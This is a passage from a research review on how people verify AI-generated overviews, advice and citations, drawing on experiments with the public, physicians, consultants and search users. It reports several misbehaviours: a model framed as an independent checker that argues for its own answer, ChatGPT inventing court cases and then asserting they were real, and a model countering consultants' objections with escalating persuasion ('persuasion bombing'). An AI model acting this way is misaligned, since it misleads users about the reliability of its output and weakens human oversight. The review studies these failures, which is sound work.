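| Wrong entries accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 59% |
| Gap | 65 points | 65 points | 39 points |

Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, and the small differences could be due to chance. But this average is misleading, as the calculated rows, which are approximate, show. People with the justification accepted nearly everything, so they did well on right entries and badly on wrong ones. Because 70% of the entries were right, these effects largely balanced out in the average.

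People given the three paragraphs could tell right entries from wrong ones about as well as people given the full article, and were faster. They were also more likely to reject an entry, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes lacked the evidence they needed. When entries were lists or summaries, people given the full article judged them significantly more accurately than people given the justification, but the three groups did about equally well on simple entries such as a location.

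If one entry in ten were wrong, people with the full article would catch about 33 more errors per 1,000 entries than people with the justification, but they would reject about 65 more correct entries. The full article would be the better choice if missing an error was at least twice as bad as rejecting a correct entry. That is probably true for a treatment or a flat, but it may not be for a list of film titles.

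The experiment was not quite a fair test of justifications. The instructions described the text as a check by "a different AI", which would explain whether it thought the entry was correct, but the researchers had told the model to defend the entry. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. A model that actually checked the entry, or gave the case for and against it, might help people catch more errors. But an overview that argues for its own recommendation is much like the model in this study, and readers may mistake its argument for a check.

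Irons and colleagues also left out articles for which people had barely opened the supporting information. Their results therefore describe how the evidence affects people who look at it. A paragraph that appears without a click might reach more people than a link, but this experiment can't show how many would read it.

### Confidence labels

Reading a label such as "high confidence" takes much less effort than checking a source. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, and an experiment with another 5,151. Several of the researchers were at Meta at the time.

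In the survey, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and trips. But asking the AI about its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often said they looked for information elsewhere online or reviewed the AI's sources. About 95% said they checked some answers but not all.

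The interviews showed that people interpreted the confidence labels differently. Some took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the source. One person took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

Each person in the experiment saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others saw a wrong one. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with cautious or confident wording, or no indicator. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

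People who saw a confidence indicator rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and wrong ones 3.62. The averages were the same for answers marked as high confidence and low confidence, respectively. The labels were arbitrary, but they influenced people's ratings about as much as whether the answers were right. One of the wrong answers advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high.

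High-confidence labels raised the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The labels in these conditions contained no information about which answers were right, so they could only change how highly people rated answers overall. Accurate labels would do better, but perhaps not by much. If the two effects are added together, even a perfect label would have led people to rate right answers only about 0.3 points higher than wrong ones on the five-point scale.

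Warren and colleagues measured ratings rather than decisions, and people may act on a small doubt if they have money at stake. Once people learned whether the answer was right, their trust depended almost entirely on that, and the type of indicator no longer mattered. Trust also fell further after a wrong answer if it had been marked as high confidence rather than low confidence. Users could therefore start to ignore a company's labels if they are often wrong.

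### Finding what is missing

Highlights, links and labels can only mark text on the page, so they can't mark a drawback or a whole flat that an overview leaves out. A second model could compare the overview with its sources and report what is missing, but models are poor at this.

Fox and colleagues studied notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. Hospitals can have another model, called a judge, read the transcript and the note and flag problems. To test such judges, the researchers built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. They counted how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, which a judge that guessed would do 50% of the time.

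Across eight designs, judges picked out the flawed note in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. When judges saw one note at a time, as they would in a hospital, they did not flag notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes in any of the designs. Rewording the instructions or combining several votes changed how many notes judges flagged, but did not make them usefully better at choosing which notes to flag.

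Fox and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a model can compare a false statement with the transcript, but "is anything missing?" gives it no text to check. They cite AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine that gave models both an original document and an edited version. The models found most insertions but did far worse at finding deletions.

The researchers got better results by having a model first list the facts that the transcript establishes, then look for each one in the note. A question such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" has a definite answer, and a "no" identifies the omission. They built two detectors this way. One checks the facts in separate steps, and the other uses a single prompt that an automatic optimiser wrote.

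| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Correct flags per 1,000 notes, if 100 have an omission | 25 | 37 |
| False flags per 1,000 notes, if 100 have an omission | 24 | 56 |

Both detectors still miss most omissions. The single prompt finds more of them and costs about a tenth as much per note, but at the rate assumed in the table, most of its flags would be false. The version with separate steps lists the missing fact and how serious the gap is, so a doctor could dismiss a false flag quickly. In ten cases where its result differed from that of the best ordinary judge, a physician who was one of the paper's authors compared the two without knowing which was which, and agreed with the version with separate steps every time.

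Neither detector works well when a fact is missing from one part of the text but appears in another. If a comparison of printers mentioned an ink subscription only well below the price column, a detector would detect the fact and pass the comparison, but a reader who looked only at the column would miss it.

Adapting this method to overviews of products or flats would be harder. A consultation has one transcript, from which the researchers drew about 25 to 33 core facts. An overview may draw on ten web pages with hundreds of facts, most of which it should leave out, so the detector would have to identify the ones that matter. Two models that graded the importance of medical details agreed only slightly more than chance, until the researchers gave models a written guide. Which facts about a flat matter depends on the renter, so the guide would have to include what that renter wants.

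A detector that works from the retrieved pages also can't find an option that none of them mentions. It might flag that an overview left out the damp in flat A, but not that the overview left out flat B. To detect the missing flat, it would need a fuller list of what is available, like the one Lo used to find better flats than those the model recommended. Fox and colleagues tested whether their detectors find omissions, but not whether people who see the flags make better decisions.

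### The aids side by side

The table below includes only aids for which researchers measured the effect on people's answers, so it leaves out confidence labels and omission detectors. The tasks and comparison groups differ, so effect sizes are hard to compare across rows. The evidence is strongest that sources improved discrimination and that one-sided justifications worsened it. The figures for Bo and colleagues cover only the logic questions, and several others are calculated from published averages.

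| Aid | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed | Change in gap | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured figures (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Fewer: right choices on the hard pair rose from 26% to 53–58% | No clear change | Not measured | About one extra query on the hard pair |
| Highlighted words (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% | +4 points | Longer |
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% | +17 points | Almost none |
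| Withheld answer (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% | +11 points | Much longer |
| Thinking first (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% | 72% → 67% | +11 points | 30 seconds in the version with a delay |
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% | +6 points | 2 to 10 seconds |
| Source links (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | +16 points | 11 to 30 seconds |
| Three paragraphs instead of the full article (Irons and colleagues) | 26% → 19% | 91% → 84% | None | Saves 13 seconds |
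| Justification instead of the full article (Irons and colleagues) | 26% → 59% | 91% → 98% | −26 points | Saves 20 seconds |

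## Trials with professionals and failures on record

Most of the people who tested those aids were members of the public with little at stake. The 20 primary care physicians who checked drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the errors. This suggests that professionals are no better at checking, even though they know their subject and answer for the result, but the sample was small. Researchers have since run larger trials with doctors, consultants and competition screeners.

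### Screening proposals for a health prize

MIT Solve runs competitions for social enterprises. It received more than 2,200 applications in 2024, and its staff usually reject about half in a first screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could help with this step. They recruited 72 experts from among Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates, along with 156 students and recent graduates. Each person passed or failed between 10 and 30 applications from a set of 48, with a timer counting down two and a half minutes for each application.

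An application had to meet five criteria. Three were objective, such as whether a prototype existed. Solve's screeners considered the other two subjective, such as whether the application was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time.

Each person worked in two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's verdict on each criterion, and the verdict with a short written justification.

| Decisions that matched GPT-4's verdict | Verdict hidden | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
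|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 said fail, objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-4 said fail, matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Written reasons made people follow GPT-4 more often only on matters of judgment. These were the questions on which people initially agreed with GPT-4 least, and no fact in the application could settle them.

It is harder to say whether they were right to follow GPT-4. The model failed an application whenever it put the chance of meeting a criterion below 75%. Lane and colleagues chose that cut-off because Solve wanted to reject more than half of the applications, and they call it "somewhat arbitrary". With a lower cut-off, the same model would have passed some of the applications it failed. The objective criteria do have right answers, since a team either has a prototype or doesn't, but the main results measure agreement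 with GPT-4, not accuracy.

The best available evidence on quality comes from outside judges who rated the applications. They rated the selections of people who saw only the AI's verdict higher than those of people without AI or people who also saw its reasons. The verdict alone therefore seems to have helped people choose, while adding the reasons seems to have reduced that benefit and made people more likely to follow the AI.

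The experts moved towards GPT-4's "fail" verdicts about as much as the students did. But when GPT-4 recommended a pass and gave reasons, mainly the non-experts followed its recommendation.

The more people clicked around an application, the more likely they were to overrule an objective "fail" recommendation that came with reasons. They may have found evidence against the recommendation, or they may have already disagreed and gone looking for some. Everyone, including people who got no recommendations, could open an AI-written summary of each application. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding recommendations when summaries are available, and can't show the effect of the summaries themselves.

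### Doctors given wrong advice

When a medical case has a settled diagnosis, researchers can check physicians' answers against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

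| Average score | Correct recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14 points |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18 points |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on those cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on their reasoning score for each case with wrong advice.

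The course didn't make them immune to flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it didn't measure how much worse flawed advice is than no advice. Part of the gap between the two groups may come from the second group missing out on good advice.

Long experience helps more than a course, judging by a mammogram study described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were single categories, not text from a language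 model.

Experts may also have less to gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the gain.

### Sources that seem to fit

In most of these studies, people could follow the advice without checking it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, required participants to check it. The 46 physicians, who all worked in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw one from CORA, a system that retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook and is built on the open model Llama-4 Scout. They had to rate whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their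 own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Some of the gain may come from looking at the question again. No physicians did that without CORA, so the two effects can't be separated.

The ratings predicted what the physicians did when they and CORA disagreed.

| | Judged that a source supported CORA | Judged that none did |
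|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These physicians had read the passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, so inattention can't explain the lower left cell, where they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Putting sources next to a claim should help people who wouldn't otherwise look at them, but it does much less for people who read the sources and misjudge them.

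But the cell contains only 23 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for CORA's. An experiment would separate these explanations if it gave physicians the same wrong answer, with a relevant passage for some and an irrelevant one for others.

### Five diagnoses or one argument

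A list of possible diagnoses is a kind of overview, and one trial compared it with other formats. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's best guess, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

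| | Best guess | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with no AI | +5 points (not significant) | +2.5 points (not significant) | +12 points |
| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. The figures for the list count only the diagnosis ranked first. Radiologists who saw five options chose a wrong first option more than twice as often as those who saw a wrong best guess chose that guess. Spitzer and colleagues connect this with research on fault trees, suggesting that a list of five may look complete, so the reader stops trying to think of a sixth.

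But GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in different formats. Its first answer was right for 13 of the 20 cases in the list format, 15 as a best guess and 16 with reasoning, so the bottom row is based on only four to seven cases per format. In three of the seven cases where the list began with a wrong diagnosis, the right one was further down, so radiologists could have picked it without having to come up with it themselves. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, but this also removed many of the cases in which AI could make a difference.

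Step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists, whereas GPT-4's explanations of income and reoffending predictions didn't help the public. This is probably because a radiologist can compare each step with the scan.

### When help improves care

AI advice that nobody has tampered with often helps, but not reliably. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, compares two trials of GPT-4. In one, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases and scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the other, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do for patients, such as which treatment to start. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case.

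One way to close the gap between doctors and the model is to compare their reasoning. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, a customised GPT-4 wrote its own assessment of each case, then a table of where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, with comments. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI assessed the case first and 82% when they assessed it first, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources.

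When clinicians gave their diagnoses before seeing the AI's view, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it. The AI's assessment was meant to be separate from the clinician's, but it wasn't fully independent. In a sample of these cases, it contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Clinicians who take such a match as confirmation may be seeing their own opinion repeated.

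The trials above all used written cases, but in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a tool in 16 working clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the country's primary care, typed notes as usual. For 52 of the 103 officers, GPT-4o read the notes and offered guidance, with a red alert for anything it classed as incorrect or harmful.

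Experts more often rated treatment plans as appropriate when officers had the tool. The effect on patients was unclear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network, found that clinicians with a similar tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

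The Kenyan officers' main problem was relying too little on the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified. At most 82 of the unjustified responses were to the other alerts, so at least 634 were to advice the experts had rated safe and appropriate.

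To accept an alert in a busy clinic, an officer has to undo a decision, perhaps when the patient is already on the way to the pharmacy. In an experiment with written cases, accepting advice takes no extra work. That may be why overreliance is so much more common in the experiments. Officers may also have left decisions unchanged for good reasons that they didn't write down, such as a drug being out of stock.

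Another trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test wouldn't have detected a few wrong assessments among many notes.

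### Consultants and a task built to defeat GPT-4

The best-known trial outside medicine is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), though it is now mainly of historical interest. Its results were first released in September 2023. The researchers gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, such as developing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 worked 25% faster than those without AI, and graders rated their work 40% higher.

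The researchers also designed a business case to make the model fail. Solving it meant combining figures in a spreadsheet with details from interviews. According to a summary by Business Data Solutions (2026), 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

A current model might well solve the case, but the figures still show how professionals handle a model that tends to be wrong. If the groups were otherwise alike, using GPT-4 led about one in seven consultants in one group, and about one in four in the other, to miss a right answer they would have found alone. That is a large loss, but in the car experiment all 27 people who received a wrong number chose the wrong car. The consultants had the evidence in front of them and were used to working with that kind of material.

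Some consultants do challenge a model, and Randazzo, Lifshitz and colleagues studied how it responds, in work with 244 consultants from the same firm. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that when consultants questioned the model's analysis, it didn't revise the analysis but responded with more forceful arguments for it, adding appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Lifshitz told MIT Sloan that it compromises "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture", in which a person approves what an AI produces.

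That claim goes further than the finding. A model should defend a correct answer, and a longer argument does harm only if it persuades someone to drop a correct objection. The study does cast doubt on asking a model to check itself. Someone who doubts a figure in an overview learns more by checking the spreadsheet than by asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

### Invented references

Lawyers have a duty to check what they file, and some have publicly failed to do so. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, a passenger's lawyers cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

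In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded the Australian government part of its fee for a report on a system for penalising jobseekers. Deloitte had used GPT-4o for the report, which cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the false references after the government published the report.

Researchers also publish invalid citations. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (*GHOSTCITE*, 2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight computer science venues. Their software looked up each title in databases and on the web and flagged 2,530 citations that it couldn't match. Sixteen people checked those by hand over about a month and confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers. The share of papers with invalid citations was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average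 of 0.89% in the five years before.

Language models probably account for much of the increase, but not for every invalid citation, since people made up or garbled references long before ChatGPT. When the same researchers asked 13 models for citations, the models invented between 14% and 95% of them.

Their survey helps explain how such citations get through. Of the researchers who answered as authors, 41.5% admitted pasting in citation entries without checking them. Among reviewers, 76.7% said they don't thoroughly check references. Only 94 people gave valid answers, and those who care about the problem may have been more likely to respond.

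### Why the record gives no rate

In each of these cases, a check failed or never took place, even where someone had a professional duty to make one. We can't tell from them how often checks fail, because that also depends on how many errors people caught, and nobody publishes those. Suppose 100 invented references reach print in a year. Authors' checks failed half the time if they had deleted another 100 before publication, but 1% of the time if they had deleted 9,900, and the published record would look the same in either case.

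GhostCite counts both valid and invalid citations in finished papers, and roughly one in 3,000 is invalid. Calculating how often checking fails would also require knowing how many invented citations were in the drafts.

Errors that leave a trace are also more likely to be recorded. An invented court case has a name and a number, so anyone can search for it and find out whether it exists, and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look. When a report leaves out a cheaper policy, there is nothing to search for, and the client may never learn that the policy existed. The record can therefore make omissions look much rarer than they are.

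| | Reports with an invented reference | Reports that omit a better option |
|---|---|---|
| Number that exist | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance that someone notices | 30% | 1% |
| Known cases | 30 | 10 |

Going by the known cases, invented references would seem three times as common as omissions, when they are actually ten times rarer.

GhostCite has a narrower version of the same limitation. Its software compares only titles, so it passes a real paper even when its content is nothing like what the citing author claims. In the survey, 70.2% of respondents strongly supported automatic citation checks. Such a check would have caught the six fabricated cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, but it would have approved every passage that led physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study to abandon a correct answer, because those passages were real.

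## What people do with overviews in daily use, and what they say they do

Browsing records include all of a person's searches, even those where nothing went wrong, which published reports of failures leave out. These records suggest that people open far fewer sources than surveys imply.

### Hiding the overviews

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a field experiment with 1,065 people in the US who searched with Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, chosen at random. For another 374, it removed the overviews as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In each of the first two groups, more than 95% of people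 said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

The researchers have since revised their figures, most recently in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026). When an overview appeared, it reduced clicks on unpaid links to outside sites by 39.8% and increased searches without any such click by 34.5%. PPC Land, a trade publication on search marketing, reports the averages behind these percentages, which come from 68,089 searches.

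| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to an outside site | 73% | 54% |

Google produced an overview for about 41% of searches. On the rest, the two groups clicked about equally often, as one would expect if the overviews caused the difference. Both groups ran about the same number of searches and clicked on about the same number of adverts. About 60% of people kept the extension after the two weeks, and the researchers moved each of them to the other group. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, the researchers told Seufert that people again clicked more when they couldn't see overviews.

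According to PPC Land, people with and without overviews were similar in how long they stayed on a site, how often they left within ten seconds, and how often they used the back button. A Google executive has called the clicks that people still make after seeing an overview "higher-quality", but if overviews mainly prevented pointless visits, people without them should have made more visits that they quickly abandoned.

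Overviews did not make people more satisfied either. Both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal told Seufert that people answered these questions only at the end of the two weeks, so they may have forgotten small gains in convenience. Larger differences could still show up in the answers, since people sent to AI Mode gave ratings about a point lower, even though many others in that group had already dropped out or found a way to avoid it.

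Before the study in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* began, Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered plans to examine clicks, scrolling, time on pages, and survey responses about people's experience. The study did not measure decision quality, such as whether someone found the right answer or bought the right laptop.

People click links for reasons other than checking an overview, so fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking either. When a results page has only links, people usually have to open one to get their answer. If there is an overview above the links, they may already have the answer, and may click to check it, to find more detail or to reach a site they wanted anyway. The drop from 0.62 to 0.37 therefore shows how many visits overviews replaced. The 73% figure is better evidence about checking. People opened no outside site from the results page for that share of overviews,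 so they can have checked at most 27% of overviews that way.

The lost visits could still make people less likely to discover options the overview omitted. Someone who opens two sites about prams may come across a model the overview left out, even without suspecting anything was missing. But the evidence on shopping is thin. The effect on clicks was clear for informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. For transactional searches, only 12% of the total, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero, though with so few searches they could have missed a real one.

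The effect on clicks also came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Overviews further down made no measurable difference. Google chooses the position, so searches with an overview at the top may also have differed from those with one further down. Overviews may still influence people's attitudes when they don't affect clicks. In the experiment on raw milk and fluoride, one-sided overviews in the middle of the page shifted attitudes.

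### Which links people open

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center looked at how often people open the sources that an overview cites. They used browsing records for March 2025 from a panel of 900 adults meant to represent the US population. About 18% of the panel's searches produced an overview.

| After visiting a results page | With an overview | Without one |
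|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Clicked on a source cited in the overview | about 1% | – |

The researchers didn't assign people to see overviews or not, so part of the difference between the columns may come from what people were searching for. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how people worded their searches and for differences between individuals. Google dismissed the data as relying on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which isn't affected by differences in what people searched for, supports the finding that overviews reduce clicks.

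The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after people had seen them, and by then some overviews may have cited different sources. They recorded at most three cited links per overview. They also looked only at the next page a person visited, so they would have missed anyone who opened an ordinary result first, then went back and opened a cited source.

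In the later experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That is about three clicks on cited links per 100 overviews if "all clicks" covers only searches with an overview, or about ten if it covers all searches, so people left most citations unopened in either case.

Chatbot users don't seem to open many sources either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put set questions to nine chatbots and judge how accurate the answers were. One question was whether renewable energy or carbon capture is more effective against climate change. Students hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at rates of only about 22% and 12%. Most satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5, and they were high even for Qwen, whose references the researchers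 had rated least accurate.

This was a small, preliminary study of chatbots from mid-2025, and students could read a source's name without moving the mouse to it. But the students had explicit instructions to judge accuracy, unlike people at home. People in other experiments also opened sources more often than people in the browsing records did.

| Setting | Cited sources opened |
|---|---|
| Google in daily use, 2025 (Chapekis and colleagues) | After about 1% of visits |
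| Google in daily use, 2026 (calculated from Agarwal and Sen) | About 3 to 10 clicks per 100 overviews |
| Judging chatbot answers (Ouyang and Narechania) | Up to about 12% |
| Yes-or-no questions (Kim and colleagues) | About a quarter of answers with links |
| Earbuds, flats and other choices (Zheng and colleagues) | 37% to 46% of answers |

The studies count clicks in different ways, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Laboratory figures probably overstate how often people open sources at home. People in experiments know that somebody is watching, and most have been told to evaluate the answer, whereas many everyday searches don't need checking.

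### Checks that leave no click

People can check an answer without opening its links. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which pages 199 people visited while answering six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, with links, and was wrong half the time. People could also use any other source. Of the pages they opened that weren't AI tools, only 1% were pages the chatbot had linked to.

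In this experiment, counting clicks on citations would have missed nearly all the checking. The set-up exaggerates the undercount, because a button next to the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, which was easier than following the chatbot's links. Even so, the experiment shows that a low click rate doesn't necessarily mean people rarely check.

Opening more pages didn't necessarily help people answer correctly. In a study by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted a second AI source were more likely to be right, but people who used ordinary web search were not. The researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results, so search may work better for everyday questions. The second AI may have helped because it was right more often than the first, which the researchers had set to fail on half the questions.

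Some people checked every answer and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots and much less on the answer itself. The researchers had excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. That is a reasonable way to remove people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed some who accept answers this quickly at home.

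Companies that run chatbots can see whether users challenge an answer within the conversation. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. Another Claude model labelled each conversation for 11 user behaviours, including checking facts, questioning the chatbot's reasoning and pointing out missing context.

In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced a finished item such as a document, an app or some code. In those conversations, users gave more detailed instructions but scrutinised the result less.

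| Share of conversations in which the user... | Difference when Claude produced a finished item |
|---|---|
| Made their goal clear | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 points |

A buyer's guide with headings and a table may therefore get less scrutiny than the same advice in a chat. Anthropic suggests that people assume a polished result is finished. It also offers two less worrying explanations. Accuracy may matter less for some of these items, such as a web page's design, and people may test them outside the chat, for example by running the code.

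Users who went back and forth to refine an answer were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. Questioning an answer is itself a way of continuing the conversation, so this doesn't mean that refining an answer makes people more critical. The sample also left out conversations with only one question and one answer, such as when someone asks for the best vacuum cleaner, reads the reply and leaves. Many people may use overviews this way.

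### What people say

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults by researchers at Google and the Ad Council, a US non-profit that runs public information campaigns. In the survey, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. AI users and non-users gave similar answers, so a lack of awareness probably can't explain why people leave so many sources unopened.

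The survey also included an open question about whether people check AI results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

People meant different things by "check". Some meant looking the information up elsewhere, following the links or asking someone who knows. Others meant reading the answer through for sense, relevance or tone. Only 25% mentioned comparing it with another source. More may do so, since nobody asked for a full list, but the 75% clearly includes some checks that would not reveal a plausible mistake.

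People often said they didn't check because they used AI only for unimportant things or because checking would defeat its purpose. "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick", one person wrote. Others had checked at first and stopped once the answers seemed reliable. That fits the research on complacency, in which people monitored a steady system less closely after a while.

Workers have more reason to check, because colleagues and clients see their mistakes. Kelley and colleagues describe a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers said they checked AI output against its references or independent sources. They also said a lack of time limited how critically they could think. The questionnaire had prompted them to think about this subject, which may have reminded them of times when they did check.

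People's descriptions of their own AI use can be badly wrong even when they have no obvious reason to lie. For *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 people ranked how often they used AI in eight ways for personal questions. They then let the researchers' software analyse their chat histories, about 140,000 messages in all.

Four of the eight ways leave the judgment to the model. For example, someone asks "What should my fitness goals be?", which requests a decision without an overview of the options. The other four leave the judgment to the person, as when someone asks for an overview of some approaches to setting fitness goals.

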